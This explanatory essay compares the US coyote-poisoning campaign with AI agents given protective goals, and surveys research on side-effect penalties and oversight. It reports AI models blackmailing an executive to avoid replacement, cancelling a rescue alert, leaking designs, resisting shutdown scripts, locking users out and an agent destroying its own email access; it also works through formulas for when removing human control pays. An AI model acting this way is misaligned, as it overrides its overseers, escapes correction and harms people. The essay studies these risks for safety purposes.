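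Some defences act before a person can. In an example from Microsoft, an attacker tries to steal someone's login details. Built-in defences lock the account and isolate the compromised device within seconds, before the intruder can move to other machines, while an AI agent begins to investigate. This is much like the herder shooting a coyote as it seizes a lamb, except that an administrator can unlock the account if it was a false alarm.

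### An agent that disabled its own email

A language-model agent that can run commands on a computer has far more options than a short list of defensive actions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, storage and the ability to run commands, then invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to such tools.

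One of the agents, Ash, used the language model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, within limits. It later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email about it. Ash couldn't, because it had no tool for deleting emails.

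Ash had milder options. As Shapira and colleagues point out, it could have asked Natalie to change the password, which would have made the email harmless. It could also have told her that it couldn't delete the message and done nothing more.

Ash offered some partial solutions, but Natalie kept pressing for deletion. Ash then mentioned that it could reset the whole email account on its own machine, and Natalie asked it to. Ash kept looking for alternatives and presented the reset again as a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved it, then approved it again when Ash checked with her. Ash deleted its local email setup and lost access to its mail. Chris, whom nobody had consulted, had to reinstall the email setup by hand.

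The reset did not protect the secret. Ash had reported that the secret was gone, but Chris found the message still in the mailbox, which was on the email provider's servers and unaffected by the reset. Because Ash had deleted its own access, it could no longer check the mailbox, or remove the message even if someone gave it the right tool. The next day, Chris asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Ash announced that "Nuclear options work" and revealed to a wider audience that there had been a secret.

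Natalie, who wasn't Ash's owner, had given it a password to protect. Ash acted before the password had leaked, so its intervention was preemptive, and it was also disproportionate. But the case is weak evidence that agents choose drastic protection by themselves. Ash suggested the email reset but hesitated to carry it out, and Natalie asked for it and then confirmed it twice. She lost nothing when the email stopped working, much as sheep ranchers could ask for poison while neighbouring cattlemen bore some of the harm.

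The same agent protected other information badly. Another researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to hand over the senders and subjects of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. A different agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the full email containing it. Ash's behaviour in both cases makes more sense as giving in to whoever was pressing it than as a strong commitment to guarding secrets.

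Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not try to estimate how often they occur. Their agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to act autonomously, and usually asked for detailed instructions. Faults in the software meant to let the agents run scheduled tasks may have caused some of this.

### Lock-outs and reports to the authorities

In May 2025, Anthropic had already described a model that took much more initiative, Claude Opus 4, in its system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. In some tests, the model's users were doing something seriously wrong. When it had access to a command line and was told, for example, to take initiative, it frequently took bold action without asking anyone. This included locking users out of systems it could control and sending evidence of the wrongdoing to journalists and law-enforcement officials.

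In these tests the model was acting to protect people whom the wrongdoing might hurt, rather than itself or an asset that its users had assigned. In some cases the harm might not yet have happened. The model targeted particular users and had evidence against them, which is more like pursuing a suspected offender than acting against a whole class of threats. The instruction to take initiative probably mattered a great deal, because it left the model to decide what needed protection and how far to go.

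Reporting serious wrongdoing can be right, but Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. An agent that has read only half of an email exchange could lock out or report someone who has done nothing wrong. Locking that person out would also make it harder for them to correct the mistake.

### Models facing replacement

The system card also reported that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to avoid being shut down. In June 2025, Anthropic published follow-up experiments on 16 models from several developers and called the behaviour agentic misalignment.

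Each model played an AI agent that handled email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In some versions, its instructions gave it a goal, usually to serve American interests, but it learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook. In others, it learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it later that day. The researchers tested these conditions separately and together, and ran a control version with neither.

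The model could use private information about the executive to blackmail him. In another scenario, it could leak confidential designs to a rival company that seemed to share its goal. The table shows how often some of the models did so, out of 100 attempts each.

| Model | Blackmail, replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, replacement only | Leaking designs, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
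| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the model faced only replacement, it had no assigned goal to defend, and it learned from the emails that its successor would have the same priorities. Any blackmail therefore mainly defended the model itself, although some models reasoned that shutting them down would also hurt the company. When the model faced only a goal conflict, it learned from the emails that it was guaranteed to keep its position, so the leaks served its goal. The company had assigned that goal but was abandoning it, so the model was defending its instructions against people entitled to change them.

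The models differed in whether the threat of replacement alone led them to blackmail. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 80% of attempts when it had a goal to protect, but never when only its own replacement was at stake. Claude Opus 4 did so in most attempts either way. Across all 16 models, the average blackmail rate was 62% when the models had a goal to protect and also faced replacement, and 33% when they only faced replacement. Having a goal to protect therefore seems to have made blackmail more likely, though part of the difference may be because models in the replacement-only condition were told that their successor would share their priorities.

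In the control version, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. Opportunity alone doesn't explain why models harmed people in the other versions.

Anthropic also tested a more extreme scenario, which came closer than any of the other experiments to the elimination of a threat. The executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help, although its instructions said to do so only for false alarms. When they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled the alert in more than half their attempts. Anthropic left out models that also cancelled it when they had no conflict with the executive, since they might have misunderstood the situation.

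Direct orders reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it. An order not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, while an order not to disclose confidential information cut leaks only from 96% to 75%. The choice of goal made a larger difference. When there was only a goal conflict, Claude Opus 4 leaked the designs in 84% of runs if its goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2% if its goal was to put ethical principles first.

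Anthropic itself acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers deliberately closed off milder options by implying that colleagues had failed to persuade the executive and that the chief executive and the board were unreachable. They put the damaging information beside the news of the replacement, which may have suggested to the model that it was supposed to use that information. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of the Claude models more likely to misbehave. Anthropic says that models generally preferred ethical ways of pursuing their goals when these were available, and that it had seen no such misbehaviour in real use.

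We therefore can't use these rates to estimate how often a model would do this at work. They are more useful for comparing conditions, because the control version had much the same artificial setting and almost no misconduct. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones.

The artificial setting may also have had the opposite effect, making models behave better than they would outside a test. In another experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the attempts where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. However, a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision, and Claude Opus 4 called the situation real in only about a fifth of the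 500 attempts.

In all these scenarios, the model acted before the executive had replaced it or the company had fully changed course. In the blackmail tests, the model had unusually strong evidence of the threat, because it had read the executive's plan and knew the hour it would take effect. Anthropic notes that a model might also act against people who pose a threat that isn't yet imminent, but it did not test this. Such a model would more closely resemble the predator-control agents who put out 1080 every autumn.

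## What turned protection into elimination, and whether it would do so in AI

Seven features of the coyote campaign help explain how a programme to protect livestock came to put poison across half the West. Most of them are present in some of the other cases and absent from others, so comparing the cases gives a rough idea of how much each feature mattered.

| Cause | Cases that show it | Cases that do not |
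|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the asset did not count | Coyote poisoning; removals in the CAGE network | Macquarie after 2010; the Survey's rule for bears |
| The threat class replaced the offender | Coyotes; Yellowstone's predators; rats on Macquarie | Bears; Washington's wolves; the blackmail tests |
| Success meant kills | Coyotes, at least until the 1960s | Nevada's pronghorn; Macquarie; CAGE |
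| Beneficiaries paid for the work and judged it | Coyotes from 1918 | Yellowstone; Macquarie |
| The threat recovered | Coyotes; wolf packs in the Rockies; CAGE's attackers | Wolves in most states by 1950; Macquarie |
| Tools reached beyond the target | Poison stations; M-44s; Macquarie's bait; Ash's email reset | Rifles; the poisoned sheep collar |
| No stopping rule, or no evaluation | The 1915 and 1931 laws; Yellowstone | Nevada; Macquarie; the Mexican wolf memo |

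Only the coyote campaign had all seven factors, so that case alone can't show which of them turned protection into elimination. The other cases are more useful because each lacks at least one.

The team on Macquarie Island wiped out whole pest species there with a poison that also killed gulls and petrels, yet the work ended and the seabirds are recovering. So using a broad tool to kill a whole class of animals doesn't always lead to overreach. On Macquarie, the pests could return only by ship, the team had a test for when it had finished, and dead seabirds counted as a loss under its goal.

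Yellowstone's rangers killed the park's last wolves even though no woolgrowers were paying for the hunting, so paying clients can't have been necessary for elimination. Some rangers could sell the pelts, but these brought in little compared with a livestock tax. The park also reported on its game every year, but this didn't stop the killing because nobody had decided how many elk would be enough.

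In Nevada, the hunters worked for the same federal programme that killed coyotes elsewhere, but they had a target for the number of fawns and eventually stopped. This was only one herd, and a state department outside the federal programme had set the terms, which may have mattered as much as the target.

The best evidence that it matters whether harm is counted is the Biological Survey's 1931 instructions, which spared bears that had done no damage but not coyotes that had done none. The agency, the hunters and the year were the same, and the main difference was that sportsmen counted a dead bear as a loss. The CAGE network gives a reason for caution, because the only reward there that penalised restoring a machine produced the most restorations.

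Counting kills was misleading when the threat could recover. If coyotes bounce back, hunters kill more the next year, and the total looks like good work. The count also can't show that the sheep are safe enough for the hunting to stop. The Service conceded in 1975 that kills were not a measure of success.

### Causes in the goal and causes in the institution

Three of the causes are flaws in the goal itself, which leaves out some harms, targets a whole class, and has no stopping rule. Any instruction could contain these flaws, and they would affect a hunter or a program that carried it out. Another cause, payment by the beneficiaries, comes from how the institution is set up. The breeding rate of coyotes and the reach of a poison are not part of the goal or the institution, but they determine how much harm a badly written goal can do.

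Kill counts are harder to classify. In an agency, the measure of success is separate from the official goal and can gradually replace it, which sociologists call goal displacement. Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) gives the classic account. Organisations train officials to follow rules and reward them with secure careers for doing so, until following the rules, which began as a means, becomes an end in itself. The Leopold board described predator control in almost the same words in 1964.

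Later sociologists found other routes to the same result. In the 1950s, Peter Blau studied a state employment office where supervisors counted interviews. He found that staff hurried people through interviews instead of finding them jobs. In 1949, Philip Selznick showed how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, won the support of powerful local farm interests by giving them a share in its decisions, and then adopted some of their aims.

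Selznick's account fits the Survey best, because the Survey gained money and political protection from the woolgrowers while its scientists lost influence. A theory in which officials simply enlarge their own agency fits less well. Mammalogists did accuse the Survey of "drumming up business" after the joint inspection of 1930, and Dunlap found a similar complaint in a letter of 1967. But the workforce fell by more than half between the early 1940s and 1971, while poison stations still covered the range.

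An AI agent has no salary or pension to protect, but training can still lead it to pursue a means as an end. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It also came to value collecting the keys, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of them, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as training covers more kinds of situation, and notes that many known examples depend on very simple systems.

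Companies that sell AI agents could also recreate the institutional causes. A firm that sells an agent to guard networks depends on customers who want no intrusions, and it may advertise how many threats the agent has blocked. The people whose legitimate connections the agent cuts off are usually not the firm's customers.

### Did the agency do what people wanted?

Perhaps elimination was the goal from the start and did not displace protection. Massachusetts Bay and Virginia were offering bounties on wolves by the 1630s. On the western range, according to Dunlap, cowboys seem to have regarded poisoning any carcass they found as almost a social duty. Friends of wildlife were often hostile to predators too. William Hornaday, who campaigned to protect songbirds, called the wolf a "master of cunning and the acme of cruelty", and the Audubon Society killed predators on its own preserves. Congress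 wrote "eradication" into the 1931 Act. That year the head of the House subcommittee on farm spending believed the programme existed to "get rid of" the animals.

On this view, the agency understood its instructions correctly. Its *principals*, the people it worked for, wanted extermination, and it carried out as much of it as it could. The campaign would then offer no evidence that a limited protective goal grows into something larger.

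This is mostly right for wolves. Even some of the Survey's critics were willing to give wolves up, so the Survey was defying hardly anyone's wishes.

The evidence on coyotes is mixed. Officials' statements don't settle much, because by 1928 they had good political reasons to deny that they were exterminating anything. The disagreement among the principals, such as that between Colorado's sheep ranchers and cattlemen, is more informative. If Kalmbach was right that the Service discarded its own limits on 1080 within two years, its staff were still serving the sheep owners but had gone beyond a written restriction to do so.

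The objection also doesn't explain why the sheep owners wanted extermination. Some hated coyotes, but they also wanted to lose as few lambs as possible, and their lambs were safest in a county without coyotes. They had moved from targeting the coyotes that killed lambs to targeting all coyotes before the agency did. If so, the goal had already widened in the request, and an obedient agent would not guard against that. When Natalie asked Ash to reset its email, for example, Ash did what she wanted, and Chris had to repair the damage.

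Ranchers wanted dead coyotes and more grass. No one asked for the side effects, such as black-footed ferrets losing their food. The historical record is therefore weak evidence that agents misread protective goals, but much better evidence that they carry out those goals in ways that harm whatever the goals leave out.

### When a remote threat becomes worth removing

A simple calculation shows why a patient agent might remove threats that a herder would ignore. Suppose something has a probability p of harming the asset in each period, and each harm costs V. Over T periods the expected loss is pVT. If removing the threat costs C and the removal lasts, it pays once

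pVT > C.

Take a threat with one chance in a thousand of striking in any period (p = 0.001), a loss of V = 1,000 and a removal cost of C = 50. The expected loss is 1 per period, so removal breaks even at 50 periods and pays after that. An agent that looks ahead 20 periods would leave this threat alone, and one that looks ahead 500 would remove it today, although most likely nothing would happen in the first 500 periods or so. (The chance of no strike in 500 periods is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.)

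If the harm can happen only once, because it destroys the asset, the expected loss is V(1 − (1 − p)ᵀ), and removal becomes worthwhile from period 52. For an agent that values later periods less, removal may never become worthwhile. If the agent values each period at 0.98 times the one before, the expected losses total 50 even over an unlimited future, so removal at best breaks even.

Easier removal has the same effect as a longer horizon. If removal takes 1 unit of resources instead of 50, a threat that strikes once in 100,000 periods becomes worth removing once the horizon reaches 100 periods. The Survey had to send a man with a horse carcass to each bait station, but a program that can block one network address can block a million with little extra effort.

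The formula also explains why recovery can either discourage killing or encourage a more permanent method. If coyotes refill a district after ten periods, clearing it saves only 10, which is less than the cost of 50. Recovery would therefore have discouraged the killing if anyone had compared the saving with the cost. When killing costs so little that it is worthwhile despite recovery, somebody has to keep repeating it, and a more permanent method becomes attractive.

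Having a milder measure available affects whether elimination is worthwhile more than a shorter time horizon does. Suppose a fence stops nine attacks in ten. The remaining risk is an expected loss of only 0.1 per period, so killing the predator as well would take 500 periods to become worthwhile.

The calculation doesn't depend on hostility, so it applies equally to an administrator who might switch off the guard at the wrong moment. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance per period that the administrator does this and lets in an intruder who does 1,000 units of damage, locking the administrator out at a loss of 50 units breaks even after 50 periods, just as it would for the intruder.

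### The chess robot and the off switch

The idea that an agent might act against people who can stop it is older than today's language models. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless someone explicitly counteracts this. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since its goal includes no penalty for murder.

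The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to express Omohundro's argument mathematically.

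The chess robot has to work out that its off switch threatens its chess goal, but an agent with a protective goal already has instructions to look for anything that could leave the asset exposed.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when removing human control would pay. The agent earns a reward of 1 in every step while it runs. Each step's reward is worth γ times the one before, so an agent with γ near 1 cares a great deal about the distant future. People shut it down with probability p per step. If it cooperates, its expected total is

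1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Alternatively, it can pay C at the start, give up that step's reward and end the risk of shutdown for good, which is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth 50.25 steps of reward. Freedom from shutdown is worth 99, before subtracting any penalty for confronting people, so the agent gains by confronting them if the penalty is less than 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, this limit falls to 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, confrontation leaves the agent worse off even with no penalty.

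Saklakov concludes that an agent with no built-in aversion to harming people "will almost inevitably" have a reason to remove the off switch, but confrontation is the worse choice for the agent in four of the paper's six examples. The general claim relies on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is weaker than Saklakov suggests. They considered shuffling the rewards among the situations an agent could reach. Shutdown leads to a single situation that never changes, while staying on leads to many, so at least as many shuffles favour staying on as favour shutting down, which doesn't show that nearly all of them favour staying on.

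Thorstad objects to the counting of reachable states itself. If the shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could do nothing but count sheep forever, the same theorem would imply that most shuffles favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make agents safe, which nobody believes, or the number of reachable states is a poor guide to what a particular agent will want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that it may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, unless the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

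Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards options that leave less to chance, a result that may matter more for protective goals. A coyote left alive might still attack livestock, and a supervisor might change an agent's instructions, so both leave something to chance.

### Reasons to hold back

An agent with a bounded task has less to gain from eliminating a threat. In the first example, an agent whose job ends after 20 periods can save only 20 by removing the threat, so it won't spend 50 to do it. This limit works well for an agent asked to fix one program by Friday. It helps less with guarding, which seldom has an end date, and it stops helping once removal takes less than 20.

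Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might fail to defeat people has less reason to fight, because it would be risking the benefits of cooperation. Saklakov's model assumes that every attempt succeeds. If failure is possible and leads to immediate shutdown, and the attempt has no other downside, the chance of success must exceed the value of cooperating divided by the value of freedom for it to be worthwhile. The table applies both tests to an agent with γ = 0.99.

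| Risk of shutdown per step | Highest cost worth paying if success is certain | Lowest chance of success worth taking if the attempt is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 48.7 | 51% |
| 10% | 89.8 | 9% |

An agent that expects to run for a long time has a lot to lose, so it should attempt a takeover only if it is nearly certain to succeed, while one that expects to be switched off soon might try with a one-in-ten chance. Monitoring that makes an attempt likely to fail therefore discourages it, but frequent shutdowns give this kind of agent more reason to try. Saklakov argues that if the people in charge think the agent stands to gain from a takeover, they have a reason to shut it down first. Each side may then act preemptively because it expects the other to.

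The protection that comes from risk may not last. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses human-AI mutualism, the hope that people and far more capable AI could remain partners, as a bargaining problem. One version of the hope is that AI will go on needing what people supply, so losing them would harm it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI determined to preserve itself would have reason to end that dependence, and that any deal would probably hold only until it could take over. As the agent becomes more capable, C in the calculation falls and the chance of success rises.

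The most important reply is that real agents care about more than one thing. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Language models have learned much about such values. Thorstad told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why.

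A model's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of what it will do, as Anthropic's experiments showed when models blackmailed an executive despite an order not to use personal affairs as leverage. Thorstad is also arguing mainly against a much larger claim, that AI will permanently disempower humanity. His argument makes extermination look less likely but does little to rule out ordinary overreach. An agent could value human welfare enough to reject disempowering humanity and still lock an administrator out of a network for the weekend.

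### When people ask the agent to stop

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a request to shut down can change whether an agent prefers to keep running. Elliott Thornley had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the results of running to those of being shut down will try to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. Thorstad objects that the agent in this theorem hasn't been asked to do anything. Once people ask it to shut down, it learns that they expect harm if it continues, and it may then prefer to stop if it cares about harm or about their wishes. A guard that has been cutting off customers, for example, might learn that it is doing so only when someone tells it to stand down.

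An AI agent that guards a system has an unusual reason to distrust an order to stop, because an intruder with a stolen administrator password would give the same order. The more seriously the agent takes its protective goal, the more easily it can dismiss an order to stop as part of an attack, so it needs a way to verify who gave the order.

Thorstad also reviews the largest test so far of whether models obey. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority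 over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. In a separate test, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model. That is true only after the extra instruction was added, since all three models resisted shutdown without it. But he is probably right that the models treated shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the maths rather than as a threat to their survival, and that is the more relevant finding here. The experiment involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do if it believed that an asset would suffer without it.

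### Where an agency and an AI agent differ

The comparison between the two is uneven, and the differences don't all favour the same side.

| | Wildlife agency | AI agent | Overreach by the AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and careers | Annual appropriations, paying clients, jobs to protect | None of its own, though its developer has customers | Less likely |
| Cost of each action | Wages, travel, bait | Often close to zero | More likely |
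| Attitude to the threat | Many officials and clients despised predators | Depends on training | Uncertain |
| Disagreement inside | Scientists and some rangers objected | Copies of one model tend to judge alike | More likely |
| Records | Trappers rarely looked for non-target kills | Software can log every action | Less likely, if someone reads the logs |
| Changing course | Took decades and an executive order | New instructions can take effect at once | Less likely, unless the agent resists |
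| Options when challenged | Lobbying and new wording | Could act directly on whoever oversees it | More likely |

A software agent has no financial interest in continuing its work, but this helps less than it might seem. Clients and budgets kept the coyote programme going long after outsiders had condemned it, but Yellowstone's wolves disappeared without any woolgrowers paying the rangers. The park aimed to protect elk and please visitors, treated every wolf as a threat, and never stated how many elk were enough. A developer could give an AI agent a goal like this in a single sentence.

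Of the differences that make the problem worse in AI, the low cost of each action probably matters most. Expense limited how much the Survey could do even when its goal did not. Something else would have to restrain an agent that had the same goal and could act at almost no cost.

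## How to specify a defensive goal for an AI agent

Part of that restraint can come from how people word the goal. For example, a ranch owner might have four options for the coming season that all cost the same.

| Option | Sheep lost | Predators killed | Total at 0.1 sheep per kill | Total at 0.2 sheep per kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Guard dogs and fences | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
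| Kill confirmed offenders | 25 | 3 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Kill every predator in range | 5 | 100 | 15 | 25 |

An agent told to minimise losses chooses to kill 100 predators because this saves 15 more sheep than dogs and fences would.

The owner could instead give the agent a penalty of c sheep for each predator it kills, so that it minimises L + cK, where L is the number of sheep lost and K the number of predators killed. Dogs and fences then score 20 whatever the penalty, while killing every predator scores 5 + 100c. The agent chooses dogs and fences only if c is more than 0.15. At 0.1 it still kills every predator, even though each kill counts against it. Designers of simulated networks had the same trouble choosing a penalty for each interruption.

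The charge is easier to set if the agent can identify offenders. On a range too open for dogs and fences, killing the three offenders saves 35 sheep, or nearly 12 per kill, and killing the other 97 predators saves another 20, or about 0.2 per kill. Any charge between 0.21 and 11.6 sheep per kill makes the agent stop after the first three, so the owner needs only a rough idea of what a predator is worth.

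The owner can instead give an instruction that doesn't use a price. The agent must keep losses to 25 sheep or fewer, and it must choose the option that does so with the fewest kills. Three options meet the limit, and the agent would choose dogs and fences because they kill nothing. This rule works badly if the limit is slightly too low. At a limit of 19, dogs and fences lose one sheep too many and only killing every predator is enough, so the agent would kill 100 animals. The owner can prevent this by also capping the kills and telling the agent to report back if it can't meet the limit within the cap.

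All of these instructions cover only sheep and predators, and no owner could list everything else the agent should avoid harming. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that discourages damage without requiring such a list.

### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for changing the surroundings from the reward for the task:

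r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the situation after the agent acts, and s′ is a baseline situation. The function d measures the difference between the two, and β sets how much that difference matters.

One simple measure asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But this treats all irreversible changes alike, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. A guard that had killed one coyote could kill the rest at no further charge. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, considers every possible situation x:

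d = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average amount by which the agent has made situations harder to reach. Killing one coyote out of a hundred rules out only the situations in which all hundred are alive, while killing all of them rules out every situation with a living coyote.

The choice of baseline can make this penalty harmful. Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. If the baseline is the starting situation, the agent incurs a penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because it can no longer reach any situation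 with that sushi in it. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

Agents with this penalty learned to take the sushi, which scores 0 on a scale where 1 is the ideal behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The safety measure had caused the agents to stop a harmless act by somebody else. This failure, called *interference*, is particularly worrying in a guard, which could use the same baseline and treat an administrator's deletion of old accounts as damage to prevent.

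Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But protecting something means changing what would have happened, and this baseline penalizes that change. In another gridworld, the agent earned 50 points by taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counted as a change, and the agent kept incurring a penalty for it. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt. A robot penalized in the same way would have a reason to return a rescued lamb to the coyote.

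The best baseline in these tests is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both failures.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used the same baseline with a different measure, *attainable utility preservation*. They gave the agent a set of extra goals and penalised changes in how well it could pursue them:

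penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could collect under extra goal i after taking action a. The extra goals were random, and none had to resemble what the designers cared about. The idea is that a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, probably including the right one. In one test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

The penalty uses absolute values, so it counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Turner and colleagues compared versions of the method on five gridworlds.

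| What the agent should do | Full method | Baseline is the starting situation | Penalty on losses only | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a crate where it can still be moved | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Leave the off switch working | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Leave a rescued vase off the belt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
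| Let a pallet reach a person | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The full method passed the off-switch test only because it looked nine steps ahead, and the switch took effect after two. A version that looked one step ahead compared a future worth 250 units with one worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty was based on that difference of 1, although shutdown would have lost all 250. Any method with a fixed horizon still has trouble with slow damage, such as the poisoning of prairie dogs, which took years to endanger the ferrets that ate them.

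These gridworlds are far simpler than a ranch or a company network. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of situations, which is impossible in a large environment. Attainable utility is easier to scale up. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, reported that with only one random extra goal, the agent finished its task in larger simulated worlds while avoiding many side effects.

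One problem particular to defence is that doing nothing is a poor baseline when it leads to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent at the wheel incurs no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Similarly, a guard could wipe a server that an intruder was about to wipe and incur no penalty. A second problem is that some good protection, such as clearing Macquarie Island of rats, is meant to be irreversible, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent the eradication of Yellowstone's wolves might also have prevented that of the rats.

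### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

Neither method tells designers how heavy the penalty should be. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with a weight above 1 never reached its goal, because finishing the task ended its ability to pursue anything else. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the fixed weight with one that changes during use. Several weaker AI models, the overseers, score each action that the main agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. The weight λ then changes after every step:

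new λ = λ + η × (harm − target).

The target is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.1 and a target of 5%, one violation with a harm of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so the weight returns to its starting value after 19 clean steps.

Overman and Bayati tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The table gives averages from ten runs of one game.

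| Rule | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The agent committed far fewer violations at the loosest target and earned about the same reward, which means that much of its misconduct had not increased its reward. The stricter targets did reduce the reward. A language model judged the violations during play, so the accuracy of the violation rates depends on its judgement.

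In a programming test, the trade-off was harsher. The main agent sometimes had secret instructions to put a security flaw in its best solution. Without oversight, it delivered a flawed solution on 55% of tasks and passed the tests on 29%. With a 5% target, flawed solutions fell to 5.0%, but the pass rate fell to 14.3%. That was little better than the 12.0% it achieved by always submitting its most minimal attempt.

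Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. It becomes cautious after harm occurs, so it can't help if the first violation kills the last ferrets. Their guarantee also assumes that the cautious default never causes harm. A guard's default can't simply be to do nothing, because an intruder may exploit inaction.

### No credit for a forbidden route

A penalty for damage works only if it outweighs what the agent gains from it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed removing the gain instead. Designers choose a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its goal, and the agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing that part.

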